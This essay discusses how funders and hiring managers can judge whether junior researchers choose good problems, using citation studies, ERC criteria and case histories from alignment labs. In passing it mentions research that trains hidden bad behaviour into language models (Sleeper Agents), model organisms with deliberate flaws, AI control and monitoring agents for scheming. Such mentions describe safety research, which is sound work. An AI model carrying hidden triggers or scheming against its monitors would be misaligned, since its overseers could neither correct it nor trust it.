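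The correlation doesn't justify a rule that a good candidate should have moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics. Success may cause divergence, because a scientist who does well gets the money and students to open new topics. The analysis of long-term impact covers only people with careers of at least 30 years, so it excludes those who tried to become independent early and had to leave. Even when they account for productivity, career length and the mentor's citations, the statistical models explain only 16% to 20% of the differences in mentees' impact. That impact is measured in citations, which Xing and colleagues acknowledge don't capture abilities such as research design and independent thinking.

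L is also impractical for judging junior researchers. It covers the whole careers of both people, so nobody can know it for a fellow with three papers. Because L is an average, different careers can also have the same value. A researcher with half their papers one link from the mentor's and half three links away has the same L as one whose papers are all two links away, although only the first has done anything far from the mentor's work.

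Xing and colleagues mention that mentors may restrict which projects mentees can take with them when they leave, so a change of subject that looks bold may have been forced. Mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentors had more impact in all three fields, so keeping a mentor's colleagues as co-authors isn't a bad sign. Whether mentees keep these ties also depends on circumstances such as the adviser's career stage. According to *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026), students of late-career advisers are more likely to go on working with the adviser's collaborators, except in medicine, where students of early-career advisers are more likely to do so.

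### A funder's rule for independence

The European Research Council (ERC) explicitly expects this kind of evidence from applicants for its Starting Grant, which pays up to €1.5 million over five years to researchers who defended their PhDs in the past ten years. In its *Work Programme 2027* (2026), the ERC says that an applicant "should have already shown evidence of the potential for research independence". It gives two examples, an important publication as main author and a publication without the PhD supervisor. Either is enough, and the words "for example" allow other evidence.

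The wording used to be a little stricter. *About ERC Starting Grant* (2022), a guide from the Technical University of Denmark, states that a competitive applicant "must" have shown this potential and "evidence of maturity". A paper written without the supervisor also had to be important, whereas the current text, read literally, requires importance only if the applicant relies on being the main author.

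A panel that checks for these two things will notice an applicant who has only been a minor author on a supervisor's papers, but it will learn much less about who chose the questions. If the fellow's paper on probes is important enough, it would pass because he is its main author, even though his mentor posed the question. A paper without the PhD supervisor would pass even if a fellowship mentor had assigned the topic. A student who chose every question alone but added the supervisor's name out of courtesy and let a colleague be first author would fail both checks.

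Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, say the criterion of having a paper without the supervisor is easy to game, since a supervisor who knows about it can stay off one paper. They also found that some papers applicants listed as written without their supervisor had a co-supervisor as a coauthor. They propose instead measuring the share of a researcher's topics that the supervisors have never worked on, and they tried this on four researchers. One, whom they call RD, had written 25% of his or her papers without either of two supervisors, which would satisfy the ERC's example, but all of those papers were on topics where a supervisor was already active.

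RD might still have been original in connecting the two supervisors' fields, which had no joint papers. Van den Besselaar and Sandström checked the dates and found that the supervisors had started publishing on these topics years before RD did, so dependence was more likely. Dates can also support the opposite conclusion, because supervisors sometimes follow a former student into a new subject. To catch such cases, the method includes the supervisor's publications from the ten years before the student's PhD began.

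They argue for explicit measures partly because panels judge independence unevenly. They cite earlier research in which evaluators often considered women dependent on their supervisors, but more often considered men independent, even when the men had followed their supervisors' lines of research. The study covers only four researchers, though, so it illustrates how independence could be measured but can't establish that the measure predicts good work.

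Besides applying its rule about publications, the ERC has its panels judge separately whether the project addresses important questions, whether the applicant thinks creatively and originally, and whether they can carry the project out. Applicants can list up to ten outputs and explain their role in each, and those who reach the second stage have an interview. The rule is best understood as a low bar that most serious applicants will clear.

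### Which follow-up, and what they dropped

A finished project usually suggests several others, and the choice between them reveals more about the researcher's judgment if it depends on what the project found. The fellow found that a refitted probe still works. This made it more valuable to detect drift with little effort, because a company now had a reason to refit its probes at the right moment. If fine-tuning had erased the information about deception, knowing when a probe had failed would have been less useful. Repeating the project on three more models would have made sense whatever he had found, so it would be weaker evidence that he had thought about what to do next.

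A researcher may have written a dull follow-up only because a reviewer demanded it or a grant had promised it. The idea for a clever follow-up may have come from a reviewer too, or from the "future work" paragraph of somebody else's paper. Assessors should also be careful about judging a follow-up by its reception. Xing and colleagues cite research on a "pivot penalty", which found that papers far from an author's earlier work tend to get fewer citations. A modest response to a researcher's first paper in a new area may reflect that penalty more than the quality of the question.

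Dropped projects are harder to find because people rarely publish them, but they turn up in grant reports, old proposals and abandoned folders of code. When a researcher dropped a project often matters more than the fact that she dropped it. Suppose her first experiment, in week two, shows that the effect she wanted to study barely exists. She loses little by stopping in week three, and she has learned something. If she stops in month nine, after trying six variations on the same experiment, she probably found it hard to admit that the question was a poor one. A researcher who has never dropped a project may have chosen very well, or may have picked only questions that couldn't fail.

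Nanda advises newcomers without a mentor to try unambitious projects and to be willing to give them up. During a project's early, exploratory phase, he suggests asking every day or two whether one has learned anything, and changing tools if not. Someone who follows this advice will leave a series of small abandoned projects, which an assessor who expects a list of finished papers could mistake for a lack of persistence.

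Projects also stop because the money runs out, a collaborator leaves or a rival publishes first, and none of these reflects on the original choice. A researcher may also spend months on a hopeless question because a contract requires a final report. The assessor needs to know what the person had learned when they stopped, and whether they were free to stop sooner. Teams occasionally publish their reasons, as Nanda's did when it changed direction, but individuals seldom do. A candidate can also choose which abandoned projects to mention, and will prefer those that make the decision to stop look wise. Another group's later success with a dropped idea counts against that decision only if the same approach was feasible at the time.

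### Getting in early

When a researcher enters a subject before it becomes popular, some of the apparent reward for foresight comes from being there first. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, studied 2,407 papers on the theory of networks, a field in which physicists had done almost nothing before the late 1990s. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, and the next tenth, published only a little later, averaged 26.

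Newman explains this with a model in which authors tend to cite papers that already have many citations. In the model, the first papers on a subject get cited because there is nothing else to cite, and those citations attract more, whatever the papers contain. He concludes, half-seriously, that someone who wants to be famous should write a modest paper in next year's hottest field rather than an outstanding one in this year's. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) attributes a gap in citations between papers led by men and by women to the same advantage. An assessor who rewards early entry by counting citations may therefore also be rewarding whoever had the chance to start first.

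A partial remedy is to compare early papers with other early papers. Newman measured how far each paper's citations exceeded the average for papers published at about the same time. By this measure, a 2006 paper with 63 citations ranked slightly above the most cited paper in the collection, which had 2,623. The comparison removes the benefit of being early, but it also removes any credit for choosing to enter the field early, which is a matter of problem selection. To judge that choice, the assessor needs to know why the person entered.

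When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had achieved so much by 26, he replied, "I think I'm decent at what I do, but it's mostly luck". He had joined mechanistic interpretability when it was exciting but tiny. He said people in a fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. He also gave himself some credit for taking and creating opportunities.

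His account of how he entered the field supports him. He took a gap year and did three internships in AI safety, none of which he enjoyed much. Then Olah offered him a job at Anthropic, where he was about the fourth person on the interpretability team, and he fell in love with the subject. He later joined Google DeepMind as an individual researcher and ended up running the team when its lead stepped down a few months later. By his account, Olah's offer and his own enjoyment had a lot to do with this path, though from the outside it could look like a long-term bet on an unfashionable field.

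He may still have chosen well. Trying three areas before committing to a fourth is sensible, and another person might have turned Olah down. But an assessor could not tell good judgement from luck by this first move alone, and would learn more from the questions he chose afterwards.

One early success can even mislead. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang use a formal model to show that correctly predicting a rare, extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They found results consistent with this in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict such events because they are rare, while people who overreact to a hint predict them often and are occasionally right.

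The same thing could happen with research topics. Imagine 100 careful researchers and 100 impulsive ones. Ten of the careful researchers bet on an untested subject, and two succeed. Ninety of the impulsive ones do the same, and nine succeed. The careful researchers' bets succeed twice as often, yet nine of the eleven people with an early success are impulsive. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to know about the bets that failed, which is another reason to ask about dropped projects. Economic forecasts differ from research projects, and a funder that wants many risky bets may be happy to back impulsive people. But it shouldn't expect someone with one success to do better than average on the next bet.

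Several successes are better evidence of good problem choice than one, but only if they are independent. If one new subject in five takes off, a person who picks blindly will get three right in a row less than 1% of the time, but about 16 of 2,000 such people would still manage it. Three papers in one growing field reflect a single choice of field. Early luck also tends to lead to later success. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a study of funding in which applicants who had narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much further funding as those who had narrowly lost. A researcher who happened to join a subject just before it boomed may get a better job, a larger budget and stronger colleagues, which will benefit all their later papers.

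A recent hit may not be a sign that a scientist's judgement is improving. Sinatra and colleagues found that the timing of a physicist's biggest hit is random, and *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found the same in most of the groups it studied. The exception was scientists on the tenure track.

An early bet on a subject is better evidence of good problem choice if the researcher wrote down at the time why the subject would matter and was right about the reason. It also helps to know which fashionable subjects they declined and why, as when Schulman chose not to work on Q-learning.

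### When other people take up the question

If researchers with no connection to the author spend their own time on a question, they presumably think it was worth asking. This is probably the best sign of good problem selection that a public record can offer, but a citation count is a poor measure of it. Another group may cite the fellow's paper only as background on probes. They may use his 2,000 questions to train a better probe, which reflects well on his execution. They have taken up his question only if they study how probes change when a model changes. Reading four or five of the citing papers will usually show which of these happened.

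Even real uptake can have causes other than the quality of the author's question. The mentor may be famous, and Xing and colleagues found that mentees of highly cited mentors were cited more themselves. A funder may have put the topic on its list, or a new model may have made the question obvious to everyone at once. The outside researchers may be former members of the author's group. An assessor can check whether the later papers build on something specific to the author's version of the question, such as the distinction between information that fine-tuning erases and information that it moves. If they do, the author probably influenced them. If they would have looked much the same without the author's paper, the author may just have been the first of several people to have the idea.

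A lack of uptake means little for the first year or two, because other groups need time to finish their own projects. Uptake can also be hard to see, since a company that starts refitting its probes after every update may never say where it got the idea.

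## Cases from alignment research

Outsiders can check the records of a few well-known alignment researchers in some detail, because the researchers or their colleagues have talked openly about how particular projects began. An assessor will seldom have better material, and even these records have large gaps. A gap means only that evidence is missing, so it shouldn't count against the researcher.

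### Olah's agenda and the *Scaling Monosemanticity* team

Chris Olah has spent years studying whether people can look inside a neural network and work out what its parts do. He began with models that recognise images, where he and his collaborators found, for example, neurons that respond to curves. He later studied the same question in language models at Anthropic.

The main evidence that Olah chose well is that other people took up the question. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had always heard neural networks were inscrutable, until Olah's results made it seem plausible that researchers could understand them completely. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that Redwood, a non-profit alignment lab in Berkeley, also turned to interpretability around the end of 2021, after Anthropic had shared unpublished work by Olah and his collaborators. Their interest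 doesn't show that the answer makes AI safer, and both Nanda's team and Redwood later gave up the most ambitious version of this research.

An assessor who knows that Olah set the agenda still doesn't know who chose a given project within it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of millions, where each feature is meant to stand for one concept. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both pictures and text.

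Eight months earlier, before it knew the answer, the team had named extracting features from frontier models as one of the most important questions ahead. It did so in its previous paper, which had extracted features from a tiny one-layer model. The team also expected much of the agenda to depend on solving a hard engineering problem. That statement is credited to all 25 authors, though Olah, Joshua Batson and Adam Jermyn did most of the drafting.

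The team credited Trenton Bricken with first building its sparse autoencoders and arguing for them, and Lee Sharkey and his collaborators, outside Anthropic, with concentrating on the tool while Anthropic was still trying several approaches. Since other groups were doing such similar work, somebody would probably have soon asked whether the method worked on large models. But few outsiders could have answered that question for Claude 3 Sonnet, because the model is proprietary.

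*Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors and an unusually detailed contribution statement. These are a few of the credits:

| Credit | Who | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the autoencoder across several chips for training | Adly Templeton | Execution |
| Shuffling the training data at scale | Jonathan Marcus, with help from Tom Conerly | Execution |
| Arguing for regular baseline runs to compare experiments against | Tom Conerly | Within-project judgement |
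| Proposing one of the bigger improvements to the training method, and testing it in a related setting | Trenton Bricken | Within-project judgement |
| Leading the project | Tom Henighan | Unclear |
| High-level research guidance | Chris Olah | Unclear |

The first two authors, Templeton and Conerly, contributed equally, and most of their credits are for infrastructure. Andy Jones, who had written in 2021 about the shortage of engineers, extended the software so that the team could record activations and insert altered ones, which they needed to do to show that a feature influences what the model writes. The team member who called research engineers indispensable to the paper pointed readers to these credits. They show a great deal of difficult engineering, but we can't tell from them whether other engineers could have done the same work.

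If one of these engineers applied for a job, an assessor could be highly confident about their execution. Conerly and Bricken are also credited with judgement within the project. Nobody is credited with deciding to attempt Sonnet. Olah wrote the introduction and the discussion, but "high-level research guidance" could mean that he set the question or that he commented on the work once a month. Henighan may have made the decision himself. The statement doesn't show who made it. An assessor who credited Olah because of his earlier work might be right, but would be inferring it from his reputation.

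### Christiano and learning from human preferences

The agenda behind Paul Christiano's best-known experimental paper is easier to trace, but it is harder to tell who did which part of the work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and five co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict their answers, and the agent then trained using those predictions as its reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from less than an hour of human feedback. Later versions of the method became a standard step in training chatbots.

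Christiano had been arguing on his blog that an AI system could choose the actions its human overseer would most approve of, instead of pursuing a goal its designers had written down. An agent that learns from human judgements is a natural first experiment for someone with that view. He wrote the posts alone and published them before the results, so they are evidence of his own reasons for wanting the work done. Few researchers have such good evidence that they cared about a question before work on it succeeded.

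It is weaker evidence that the project was his idea, because his co-author Dario Amodei was interested in the same problem. In 2016 the two of them and four others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed overseeing AI systems with limited human feedback as a problem to work on. The method wasn't new either. The 2017 paper acknowledges that earlier researchers had trained agents on human comparisons in simpler settings, and says its main contribution is making this work with deep reinforcement learning on much harder tasks. Deciding that a known method was worth seriously trying at scale is still problem selection. If Schulman is right that the skill lies more in choosing among ideas than in having them, that decision may be a better example of the skill than inventing the method would have been.

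"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, has no contribution statement, so an outsider can't tell from it who built what. Christiano's position as first author doesn't settle how much of the engineering he did. Neither does his training as a theorist, though it might lead a reader to assume that he supplied the idea and the others supplied the code. In 2017 the paper would have been good evidence for a board that wanted him to set an agenda, but a lead who wanted someone to write training software would have had to ask his co-authors about his engineering.

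An assessor who can find out what a researcher recommended to others can see some choices that never appear in the researcher's own papers. Redwood Research's history shows what became of Christiano's advice. He sat on its board in 2021, as Redwood said in a public question-and-answer session that October. According to Shlegeris, Christiano thought interpretability was a reasonable direction for Redwood and had some initial ideas for projects. Conversations with him also persuaded Redwood that somebody should build "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who had no need to flatter Christiano, now regret the interpretability work but think Redwood had good reason to work on model organisms, so they count one disappointment and one success.

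### Perez and the Iterator label

MATS's interviewers called Ethan Perez an Iterator. The label matches his own account of how he works, but it is less helpful for understanding how some of his projects began.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained hidden bad behaviour into language models and tested whether standard safety training would remove it. Evan Hubinger is the first of its 39 authors and Perez is the last. Perez has said he approached this work, and model organisms more generally, top-down. The interviewers had classed Hubinger as a Connector, so anyone using their labels would guess that Hubinger had the idea and Perez made sure the experiments ran quickly.

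Shlegeris remembers it a little differently. He says he and his colleagues talked with Perez a good deal about what model organisms research should look like, and he thinks this was before Hubinger joined Anthropic. If he is right, Perez helped shape the direction early on. That wouldn't show that he originated it, since Redwood traced its own interest to Christiano, and several people may have reached the idea together. Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Christiano are also among the 39 authors, so they were in a position to know what happened but aren't disinterested.

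An assessor could be very confident in Perez's execution and fairly confident that he helps to open new directions as well as filling in old ones. It is much harder to judge how good his choices are on average. His method depends on starting many small projects and dropping most of them, so the published ones are those he chose to keep. Deciding which to keep may be a large part of his skill at choosing problems, but an outsider can't see how often he misjudges.

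The label fits the interviewers' other examples of Iterators just as loosely. A whole field now works on Olah's question, Nanda has moved a team from one question to another, and Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety. The label is more informative about a newcomer, who has had less chance to outgrow it.

### Nanda's team changes its question

One of Nanda's best-known early results came from a small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. He studied the model's parameters and found that it used an unexpected algorithm based on Fourier transforms. The result encouraged him to think that researchers might eventually understand everything important inside a language model. He expected the attempt to fall short, but thought the chance of getting very far justified it.

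By 2025 he had changed his mind, telling 80,000 Hours that he once saw a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. He still thought it had been right to find out how far ambitious interpretability could go.

Later that year, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explained how this had changed his team's work at Google DeepMind. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year it tried to improve measures of how well the tool could reconstruct a model's activations in an interpretable form, and Nanda doubts that he learned much. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that they, too, were optimising only a stand-in for interpretability. Nanda's team then asked what the tool was good for and tested it on tasks with a clear measure of success. It did well at suggesting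 unexpected explanations. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate, simpler methods such as probes did better.

Those first six months show why skilled execution can hide a weak choice of question. The team had a metric to improve, and a skilled team can keep improving a metric for a long time. Someone reading its progress reports would have seen competent work with steady gains. The weakness became visible only when the team compared its tool with simpler alternatives on a task that mattered independently of that metric.

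Nanda's team now starts from what it thinks has to happen for advanced AI to go well, then narrows this to problems that suit interpretability researchers and can be tested on today's models. Members may explore freely, but after about two weeks they try to find an objective task that would show whether they have learned something true and useful. Much of their old skill still applies, because people who have spent years studying the insides of models know how to change a model's behaviour through its activations and have seen many of the ways an investigation can mislead.

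This is fairly good evidence about how Nanda chooses problems. He gave up a position that many people associated with him, and he gave reasons that others can check. But the change may have owed more to new opportunities than to insight, since Nanda himself says that models had become capable enough to make practical tests possible. Redwood had also lost faith in the ambitious version by the end of 2022, so he wasn't early. The reasons for the change can't show that the new direction is better, so an assessor would also need to look at what the team did next.

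Nanda speaks for a team, and he doesn't say in his talk who first suggested comparing the autoencoders with simpler tools. A junior member's record would show papers on autoencoders followed by papers on practical tasks, whether that person had argued for the change for months or learned about it in a meeting.

### Redwood's early projects

In 2021 Redwood Research tried to build a language model that would continue pieces of fan fiction without ever describing an injury. Injuries stood in for any failure that developers must prevent every time. Redwood wrote in 2022 that success would have been, as far as it knew, the first time a deep learning system had avoided a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability, but the result fell short of that. Shlegeris presents the project as a group decision. About six people worked on it, and at first they were Redwood's whole technical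 staff.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues published the results at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the project would count as a success by publication record. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe it very differently. Shlegeris says it went surprisingly badly and has had little impact. When he asked Perez whether it had helped with later work at Anthropic on a similar kind of defence, Perez said it hadn't had much influence. Redwood's first public description also overstated the results, and the team published a correction and an apology.

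People disagree about whether the choice of project was to blame. One outside critic called the failure wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent nearly a decade on similar defences without success. Another researcher replied that anyone could tell such a story about an ambitious project once it had failed, and reported being advised against many of their own most successful projects. Shlegeris blames the size of the project more than its subject. He thinks the group should have expected its first machine-learning paper to be poor and started with a project that took a month. This criticises the choice of problem, but it depends on an honest estimate of how well the group could execute, since the same project might have been reasonable for a team that had already written several papers.

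Redwood's second big choice was interpretability. Shlegeris says he favoured it partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, and he regrets that reason more than anything else about the decision. He thinks he did have this strength, but that it had little to do with what the research needed. Nielsen's problem-solvers also look for problems that suit them, and this case shows how doing so can lead to a poor choice.

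Greenblatt, who worked on the same projects, thinks instead that many of the mistakes were in how they directed the research, such as when to give up and how to get a rough first version working, and not necessarily in their sense of which ideas were exciting. Both men think Redwood probably shouldn't have done interpretability at all, but they divide the blame differently between the choice of problem and judgement within the project. Since they disagree even though they were there and have no obvious reason to mislead each other, an outsider with only the papers should not expect to divide the blame precisely.

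Redwood based its decision to leave on evidence it had produced itself. It had developed a way to score how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounted for, and the scores for existing explanations were disappointing. Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how small language models predict whether the next word is "is" or "was", and had found many minor rules with no simple summary. In December 2022, during a week's break in an interpretability course that Redwood was teaching, Shlegeris grew steadily more doubtful that the work deserved so much of their effort.

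Most of Greenblatt's research from this period was never published. Someone looking only at his publications would miss both the work and what he learned from it, although the work helped change the organisation's direction.

### What a change of problem can reveal

By its own account, Redwood's next choices went better. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the last 20 minutes of a meeting to ask Shlegeris and Greenblatt what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Shlegeris had been giving talks on that question for years. Greenblatt now spent two weeks on it, then two months, which led to a new agenda they called AI control. The first paper took about four months, with two or three people on it at a time. Greenblatt then left most of the follow-up to others and started a project on model organisms, which produced most of its main results in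 about six weeks.

This comes about as close as a real record can to changing the problems while keeping the researchers the same. Some of the same people worked on both the disappointing projects and the successful ones. If they had simply been bad at research, the later projects should have gone badly too, so the choice of problems probably made a large difference. The comparison is imperfect because Shlegeris and Greenblatt had learned from their mistakes and language models had improved. Shlegeris also thinks they were lucky that the first control project turned out to be so easy to study. Good execution didn't carry over automatically even within the new agenda, as the follow-up took 16 or 17 months, mainly because people were dividing their attention.

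The same leaders at Redwood also chose all of these problems. Their work from 2023 onwards, taken alone, would suggest that they are excellent at choosing problems, while their work up to the end of 2022 would raise serious doubts. Two disappointments followed by two successes are too few results to show whether they became better at choosing or whether their choices vary a great deal in quality.

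A year after moving from Redwood to Anthropic, one researcher blamed their relatively low output mostly on not having found projects with good enough core ideas, and planned to collaborate more closely with Shlegeris and Greenblatt. This suggests the two had contributed something valuable to the choice of projects. But it is one person's impression, and the move changed many other things, including access to data that the researcher found more useful than expected.

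When a group changes course, an assessor can ask what convinced it, how long that took, and whether it had tested its favourite method against something simpler. Good results after the change also make it less likely that poor execution caused the earlier disappointing results. A group that publishes good papers on one agenda for five years can't provide this kind of evidence, because it may have made only one major choice and nobody has seen what it would do if the agenda started to fail.

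Some people change course whenever the fashion does, so changing course isn't a virtue in itself. Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has now overcorrected and become too reluctant to attempt ambitious work. A group may be right to stay with a long shot, because it might succeed given a few more years. Nanda's team and Redwood both gave up on fully understanding models, but these weren't independent judgments on Olah's question, since both groups had started from his work and knew each other's views.

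It also matters when people gave their reasons. Nanda published his around the time he announced the change. Redwood's fullest explanation comes from a conversation years later, when Shlegeris and Greenblatt already knew which projects had succeeded. Their frankness about their mistakes makes the account more credible, but hindsight can still make a muddled decision look reasoned. Shlegeris recalls that in late 2021 Redwood thought its injury project had gone pretty well.

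### The trouble with famous cases

In all of these cases, execution is easier to establish than problem selection, and the best evidence about selection comes from outside the finished paper: Christiano's blog, the Olah team's list of next questions, and Redwood's long conversation about what went wrong. The questions also tended to come from groups. Even when an agenda is associated with one person, someone else had often tried the method, asked the question that prompted the work, or argued for the tool.

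The researchers are also connected to one another. Christiano sat on Redwood's board, Nanda had worked for Olah, and Perez discussed model organisms with Redwood. Hoagy Cunningham studied sparse autoencoders outside Anthropic before becoming one of the 26 authors of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When these researchers agree that a problem is important, they may have formed that view by talking with friends and colleagues in the same group. An assessor who collects a reference from each of them therefore has fewer independent opinions than references.

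A more serious bias is that these records are well known because at least some of the work caught on. Other people have surely stayed with one question for a decade as Olah has, or explained an agenda on a blog before testing it, or run quick experiments and followed the promising ones, and ended up with little to show for it. Without knowing how many, we can't conclude from these cases that such habits lead to good choices. Even Redwood's failures are visible mainly because its later work made people curious about its history. A four-hour podcast about a lab that had closed after two disappointing projects would have had a much smaller audience.

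Famous researchers also leave far more evidence than the people an assessor usually judges. A fellow with two papers won't have a detailed statement covering 26 colleagues or an interviewer asking how his views have changed.

A fairer sample would start with people who weren't selected for their later success, such as the roughly 40 participants in Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp in December 2021. Shlegeris believes that many of them, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, but that doesn't show how well they choose problems. Someone could ask every participant, including those who left the field, what they decided to work on next, what they turned down and what came of those choices. Unlike another interview with Olah or Christiano, the answers would give an assessor some idea of how often an ordinary researcher's choices turn out well.

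## Asking and testing for what the record leaves open

An assessor who has read everything by a fellow with two papers may be fairly sure that the fellow can run experiments but have no idea whether he chooses questions well. The assessor can then talk to people who worked with him, interview him, or give him some work to do.

Employers in AI safety seem to give the most weight to having worked with a candidate directly, or to hearing from a trusted colleague who has. MATS found this when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It reports that this is far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Hiring mistakes are especially damaging because supervisors are so scarce. MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and it has some stake in this one because its fellowships produce such references.

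The finding plausibly applies to problem selection, since a mentor usually knows who suggested what. But someone who has worked alone, or with people the assessor has never heard of, can't supply this kind of reference. Independent researchers with unusual questions are often in that position, so a funder looking for them should rely more on interviews and tests.

### Getting more out of a reference

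Most references are too positive to be useful. The organisations in the MATS interviews gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", and much more to evaluations from known AI safety researchers. They suggested that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, execution speed, communication and independence, among other things.

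A form that scores problem choice and execution separately would be better than a letter that calls somebody talented, but it wouldn't settle who chose the problem. "Taste" can refer to the choice of question or the choice of experiments, so the form would be more useful if it asked about each under its own heading.

MATS has collected such ratings before. Halfway through its winter 2023–24 programme, it asked mentors to rate their scholars (now called fellows) out of 10. The averages were 7.4 for technical depth, 6.9 for breadth of knowledge, 7.2 for research taste and 7.0 for theory of change, which are too close together to tell us much about what the cohort was good at. Mentors also tended to rate scholars higher on depth and breadth than the scholars rated themselves.

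The mentors were much more selective when the question named an achievement. MATS asked them what each scholar could probably achieve within a year if the scholar wanted to. Of the 56 scholars, mentors thought 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and only 9 (16%) could found a new AI safety research organisation.

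Someone can write a first-author paper on a mentor's question, but a founder normally needs a question of their own, so the mentors may have seen many more good executors than agenda-setters. But a founder also has to raise money and manage people, and some mentors may have had those skills in mind. The figures are old, and they are forecasts made after about five weeks, so they don't show what the scholars went on to do. The wording is still worth copying. "Would you give him a year's funding to work on a question you hadn't seen?" is harder to answer with automatic praise than "How good is his taste?"

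It also helps to wait until there is something specific to ask referees. The AI company Generally Intelligent ran a trial project first, then used what it had learned from the interviews to request particular references, according to *Our technical hiring process* (2023). It sometimes decided against an offer at that stage. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter, which makes the answers easier to compare.

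Candidates and mentors remember the start of a project differently, so an assessor should ask each of them about it separately. The first four rows below are mainly about problem selection, and the last is about execution.

| To the candidate | To the mentor |
|---|---|
| Who proposed this question, and how did they first put it? | What had you said or written about it before he arrived? |
| What else did you consider? | Which of his ideas did you talk him out of? |
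| What did you drop, and what had you learned by then? | Who wanted to drop it? |
| What would you do next, with six months and no supervisor? | What did he want to do next, before you gave your opinion? |
| Which part of the work went wrong most often? | What did you have to fix or explain twice? |

The fellow with the probes should say that his mentor proposed the question. Saying so doesn't count against him, and it makes his claim to the week-seven idea more believable. If his mentor separately remembers him arguing for that idea for an afternoon before she agreed, the assessor can be quite confident that he chose that part of the project. If she remembers suggesting it herself, neither of them is necessarily lying. A third person may be able to settle whose idea it was. MATS's research managers, for example, meet most fellows and mentors every week and have no claim to the idea.

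Some mentors hope that fellows will take control of their projects. In one stream of MATS's empirical track, everyone works on monitoring AI agents for scheming, but the mentor says that in the best case a fellow will understand the project better than the mentor after a few weeks and have a clear vision of where it should go. An assessor could ask that mentor whether this happened and what the fellow's vision was.

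The researcher may also have a written project plan that an evaluator can ask for. In the summer of 2024, MATS's *Research Plan* assignment had fellows write two to five pages describing their project and justifying why they had chosen it "in consultation with your mentor". Like other dated proposals, the plan shows the reasons the fellow gave before the results came in. It is weaker evidence of who had the idea, because fellows typically scope their projects with their mentors in the early weeks, as *Applying to MATS* explains.

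### Interviewing the candidate

*Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, by Yong and Joseph, describes the questions candidates can expect. Yong is a former fellow of Astra, another AI safety programme, and Joseph manages research programmes at Constellation, the non-profit that runs it. Some interviewers ask candidates to think aloud about a problem, such as how to design an evaluation that detects deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The interviewer has chosen the problem, so the answer is evidence of judgement within a project. Other interviewers ask about problem selection, such as which alignment problems are most neglected or what the candidate would work on after joining the team.

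But candidates can prepare for interview questions. Yong and Joseph suggest having one or two research directions ready to defend from first principles, so a fluent answer may reflect two weeks of rehearsal or a good conversation with an AI agent. Objections are harder to rehearse for. Yong and Joseph advise candidates to hold their position when an objection isn't compelling and change their mind when it is, and say that interviewers often look for the ability to tell the difference.

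An interviewer can test this by preparing one weak objection and one strong one. Suppose the fellow says he would continue his work on detecting drift without new labels. The interviewer might first object that probes are an old technique, which he can safely dismiss, and then that fifty fresh labels a month could be enough to notice the drift, which would make his method unnecessary. If he starts working out how many labels it would take, or thinks of a setting where even fifty are hard to get, he is doing what choosing a problem requires. If he gives both objections the same polite answer, he may only have learned to defend the idea.

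Yong and Joseph also warn that interviewers may be judging how well a candidate's interests and instincts match the team's. Hiring for this match is reasonable when a lead has an existing agenda to fill, but it is a poor way to choose the head of a new group, because the board will end up with someone who shares its views and may share its blind spots. One remedy is to ask the candidate which of the organisation's projects they would stop, and why.

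Answers about past choices are better evidence than answers about plans, because other people can confirm them. A fellow who has only worked on mentors' questions can still talk about the projects he turned down. In streams where mentors pitch projects, he might explain which one he ranked second and what he learned from trying it out. If he can't remember any of the other projects, he probably didn't compare them very carefully.

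Interviewers have to judge how closely to fit their questions to each candidate. *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* argues that in high-skill jobs an interviewer will be uncertain about different things for different people, and should be free to vary the questions accordingly. An interviewer would then spend most of the hour with the fellow on how he chooses questions, and most of it with the writer of a brilliant proposal on how she finds bugs. But their answers would be hard to compare. An interviewer can keep some comparability and some flexibility by asking everyone about the same dropped project and the same next step, then using the remaining time for whatever is still unclear.

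### Two designs for a work test

In a work test, an applicant completes a task, usually one the company chose, so that an assessor can see how they work. OpenAI's *Interview guide*, for instance, mentions pair coding, take-home projects and technical tests, with formats that vary by team. Tests like these can provide good evidence of execution, but an applicant who has no say in the problem can't show how well they would choose one.

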